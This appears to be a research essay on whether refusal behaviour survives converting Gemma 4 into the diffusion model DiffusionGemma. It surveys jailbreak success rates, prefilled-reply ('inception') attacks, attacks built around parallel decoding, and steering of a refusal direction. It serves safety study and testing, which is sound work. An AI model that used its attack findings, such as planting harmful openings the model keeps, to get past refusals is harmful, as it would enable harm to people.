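Google's DiffusionGemma is the most useful case because anyone can run both the original model and the converted one, and the converted one can generate text either by diffusion or from left to right. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), the launch post from June, calls the model experimental and recommends ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most, since DiffusionGemma gives up some quality to generate text up to four times faster.

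The developers started from the public Gemma 4 weights, which had already been through safety training. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion had two stages and used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

The first stage was supervised. The developers cut training texts into blocks of 256 tokens and replaced each token in a block with a random one from the vocabulary, with a probability t drawn between 0 and 1. The model saw the undamaged prompt and earlier blocks, and learned to predict the original token at every position:

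L(θ) = −Σ log pθ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ, zₜ, H)

Here xₜ is the damaged block, H contains the prompt and earlier blocks, and zₜ is a summary of the model's previous predictions. Within a block, each position can use later positions as well as earlier ones. LLaDA's loss covers only the masked positions, but here the damaged words look like ordinary ones, so the model also has to identify which words are damaged.

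In the second stage, the model generated its own replies. Training rewarded good ones and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps, which raised its output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. The developers adapted the data from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning (RL). They list helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction following as goals. They don't mention refusal, though the list may not be complete. This matters because further training on harmless data can erode refusal, as it did in most of the models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned.

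### How a block changes during generation

DiffusionGemma fills a block with random tokens and then repeats three operations:

1. It predicts the probabilities at all 256 positions and draws a candidate token for each.
2. It ranks the positions by entropy, from most to least certain, and keeps candidates until their total entropy passes 0.1.
3. It puts new random tokens in all the other positions.

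The next round predicts every position again, including those just kept, so any token can still change. The published algorithm locks no tokens until the block is finished, although O'Donoghue and Flennerhag describe the process as "locking in correct tokens".

LLaDA turns a refusal word back into a mask if it is slightly more confident in a word elsewhere. DiffusionGemma also discards such a word, but it uses its previous predictions as an extra input in the next round, even for positions that now hold random tokens. A refusal or a compliant answer that just missed being kept can therefore still influence what follows.

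Generation stops early if the most probable tokens stay the same for two rounds and the average entropy is at most 0.005, which allows a total entropy of 1.28 over 256 positions. An even choice between two words contributes only 0.69, so generation can stop with one important word undecided if the rest of the block is nearly certain. The program then returns the most probable token at each position.

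### What Google has published about safety

Google's model card for DiffusionGemma describes its safety results only in words. It reports "minimal policy violations" without safety filters, few unjustified refusals, and major improvements over Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4 in nearly identical terms. Both documents refer to results "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so some of the text was probably carried over. Google has not published matched refusal rates for the two models.

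Such a comparison could separate the two possible causes of a change. If R is the attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of prompts, then

R(converted, diffusion) − R(original) = [R(converted, left to right) − R(original)] + [R(converted, diffusion) − R(converted, left to right)]

The first bracket gives the effect of retraining, and the second gives the effect of the decoding procedure. For capabilities, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains all three measurements, with reasoning switched on:

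| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Effect of retraining | Effect of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | −4.1 | −15.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | −2.5 | −6.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | −5.7 | −2.3 |
| Instruction following | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

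Decoding causes most of the loss in mathematics and science, while retraining causes most of it in programming. Instruction following hardly changed. Ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, so they may change about as little as instruction following did, but the capability scores don't show whether they do.

A safety version of this table would need to account for temperature. DiffusionGemma's sampler starts at a temperature of 0.8 and lowers it towards 0.4, but an average block ends at the twelfth step, when the temperature is still about 0.7. If the model's odds of refusing at some position are nine to one at temperature 1, they rise to about 16 to one at the first step and 22 to one by the twelfth. Running the left-to-right mode at temperature 1 could therefore make this difference look like a benefit of diffusion.

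Outside tests are also scarce. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used automated searches for harmful prompts and measured an ASR of about 19% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The study suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, and recommends a full set of new safety tests after any change of architecture. Gemma 4 also takes images and had the lowest ASR, so adding image input doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. But converting a model to diffusion changes how it produces text far more than adding image input does, so the same advice should apply.

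The blog post *Inception in DiffusionGemma* comes closest to a side-by-side test. It found that both DiffusionGemma and autoregressive Gemma 4 are vulnerable when someone other than the model writes part of the reply. This suggests that conversion to diffusion preserved a weakness, but it doesn't show whether the two models refuse ordinary requests equally often.

### What the weights retain

Conversion might preserve refusal because it can leave much of a model's internal processing intact. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, argue that a converted model has already learned language and mainly has to learn to generate text in a new order. They tested this on Qwen3 models by starting each diffusion model from the autoregressive weights and adding a loss term that kept its activations at every layer close to the original's.

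After 200,000 training steps, the added term raised the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts from 24.9% to 31.0% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 40.5% in one with 1.7 billion. The original representations are therefore useful for diffusion. But the training and tests were on code, and a model could keep its programming knowledge while losing the few adjustments that make it refuse. Researchers could try the same method on harmful prompts and refusals to preserve those activations too.

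Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, found that safety-related neurons largely persist in diffusion models converted from Qwen2.5. Two such models, Dream and Fast-dLLM, had attack success rates of only 1.9% and 7.0% in their normal state, so conversion evidently doesn't have to destroy refusal. But later fine-tuning may have contributed to these low rates, so they don't show how much refusal survived the conversion itself.

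Diffusion models also have a refusal direction, like the one others found in Llama and DeepSeek's distilled models. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in several masked diffusion models varied mainly along a single direction, and that moving the activations along it during generation changed refusal substantially.

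Two of their results reflect how diffusion models work:

- They could extract a usable direction even from tokens that come before the user's request. In an autoregressive model those tokens carry no information about the request, because each position can draw only on what precedes it.
- Intervening had the most effect in the early denoising steps, which fits the evidence that tokens fixed early have a strong influence on the reply.

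In a model trained on English and Chinese, a refusal direction extracted from one language also worked well in the other, but it did not transfer reliably to an autoregressive model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* takes this as a sign that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. If the two networks were trained separately, though, the failure is unsurprising, because nothing would make them encode refusal in the same way. A converted model starts from the weights of the original, so a better test would be to extract the direction from Gemma 4 and try it in DiffusionGemma. The direction could still fail to transfer if retraining had rotated it without weakening refusal.

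### Does the sampler matter by itself?

Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, studied how refusal develops under both kinds of sampling. At each generation step, they computed a signal from the model's activations that tracks its internal tendency to refuse, which can reveal changes that don't appear in the text. In harmful replies, they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, where the activations move partway back towards refusal but the model never writes a refusal.

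They also used the signal to build a jailbreak detector. It recognized kinds of attack it had not been built on, which is good evidence that the signal carries information about safety. It added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defenses need. They also claim, more broadly, that the sampling strategy affects safety separately from the representations a model has learned.

Rahimi and colleagues have stated this claim with varying confidence. On the project page for their preprint, they present an "analytical framework" and write, "We show that refusal and safety outcomes depend" strongly on sampling. In their later abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they call the work an empirical study whose results "strongly indicate" a central role for the sampler. The more cautious wording is appropriate because the effects of the weights and the sampler are hard to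 separate by observing activations. A model's activations at any step depend on its weights and on the text written so far, which the sampler helped determine. Comparing an autoregressive model with a diffusion model from another developer changes both the weights and the sampler.

Tests that keep the weights fixed give mixed results. In most of Jeung and colleagues' tests, changing the order in which diffusion models fill positions made little difference, but it made a large difference for Dream on nested requests, so the sampler can matter for at least some models and attacks. All these tests compared one diffusion order with another, whereas DiffusionGemma would allow a more direct comparison between diffusion and ordinary left-to-right generation.

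### Are diffusion models harder to attack?

Several studies have found that attacks designed for autoregressive models work less well on diffusion models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports this for prompts optimized automatically against LLaDA-1.5 and for three methods that need no access to a model's internals. Those three methods had lower success rates against diffusion models than against GPT-4o.

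The proposed explanation is that each denoising step removes some of the unsafe content. Let D be the probability that the reply is unsafe, given its state at some step. The theory assumes that every further step multiplies D by a factor of at most α, which is below 1. If D is δ when an attack takes effect and n steps remain, then at the end

D ≤ δ · αⁿ

With δ = 1, α = 0.9 and 64 steps left, the bound is about 0.1%. With 8 steps left, it is 43%. If α is 0.99, the bound is still 53% with 64 steps left. The protection therefore depends on how many steps remain and how much each one helps, which is set by α. The theory does not determine α.

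To support the assumption, the study sampled replies at successive steps for 100 JailbreakBench prompts and found that the estimated D fell on average. A falling average doesn't establish the assumption, which requires improvement at every step. The estimate also counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of refusals, so a reply that apologized and then gave harmful instructions would have counted as safe.

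Li and colleagues in *DiffuGuard* and Yamabe and Sakuma both found that early tokens have a strong influence. This also limits the theory, because further steps can make a reply worse once harmful tokens are in place. D stayed high throughout generation in the study's own counterexample, a harmful request inside a harmless task.

There are at least two other explanations for the lower success rates. One is that the attacks are better suited to left-to-right models. Many of them try to make the reply open with words of agreement, which works best when a model must write its opening first and continue from there. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* raises this possibility and reports success rates of up to 97% for an attack designed around parallel decoding.

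The Gemma tests show that a prompt's success can depend heavily on which model it was developed against, even when both models are autoregressive. Prompts that the automated search developed against Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 12.3% for prompts developed against Gemma 4 itself. Testing Gemma 4 with only the older prompts would have underestimated the risk about fivefold. The gap could well be larger when the new model also generates text differently.

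The other explanation is that the models were trained differently. GPT-4o is also much more capable than the diffusion models, so it may understand disguised requests that a smaller model misreads, and give more useful answers to them. A low ASR could therefore partly reflect weaker ability.

LLaDA-1.5 resisted most of the optimized prompts even when writing strictly from left to right, which gives some reason to doubt that free ordering or parallel decoding was responsible for the resistance. Something else must have protected the model in that test, such as its training, its two-way attention or a poor fit between attack and model. Together, the studies show that many older attacks transfer badly to diffusion models. They provide much less evidence that denoising itself makes a model safe, particularly since the same models often fail when harmful text is already in the reply.

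### Can a model revise its way back to refusal?

The fifth prediction from exposure bias was that a model recovers more easily when it can replace tokens it has already generated, provided that it favors refusing at the positions it revises. DiffusionGemma meets the first condition because it can replace tokens within each block.

Google's report includes two examples of such revision on harmless questions. In the first, the prompt asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the working. DiffusionGemma's leading answer changed from −1 to −15 and then to −25, which is correct. Gemma 4 wrote −1 and corrected itself at the end. In the second, a logic puzzle, DiffusionGemma changed a likely "Yes" to "No" before finishing, whereas Gemma 4 wrote "Yes" and then gave reasons against it. The developers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they show that an opening can change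 but not how often.

Refusal may be harder to recover than the right answer to the arithmetic problem. The working later in the block supported that answer, whereas the text of a half-written harmful reply supports continuing it. The first stage of DiffusionGemma's training gives the model little practice at recovering from such text, because the wrong words in that stage are random. The chance of drawing any particular five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens is about one in 10²⁷, so a fluent harmful phrase would almost never appear inside a refusal. The RL stage did train on the model's own partial texts, but probably few of those were harmful.

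The limited evidence supports this concern. *Inception in DiffusionGemma* reports that the model often keeps a pattern someone else has supplied, even when it could overwrite it. DiffuGuard's remasking helped Dream far more than LLaDA, so the chance to revise can help when the model is inclined to use it. The evidence supports the prediction in this conditional form, but it comes mostly from defenses added to masked models.

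Revision could also remove a refusal, since refusal words in LLaDA and Dream were often the most likely choice only briefly. In a masked model, a refusal word can't be replaced once the decoder keeps it, but DiffusionGemma must keep selecting it until the block is complete. Nobody seems to have measured whether revision removes more refusals than it recovers. A researcher could test this by running DiffusionGemma twice on the same prompts, once normally and once with every token frozen as soon as the sampler keeps it.

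Even if revision helps on balance, the model can revise only text in the current block. A 600-token reply takes three blocks, and once the model starts the second, it can no longer change the first 256 tokens, just as an autoregressive model can't change what it has already written. It also can't change an opening that an operator places in the context before generation. In both cases, a converted model needs training that teaches it to stop after harmful text, as Gemma 4 would have.
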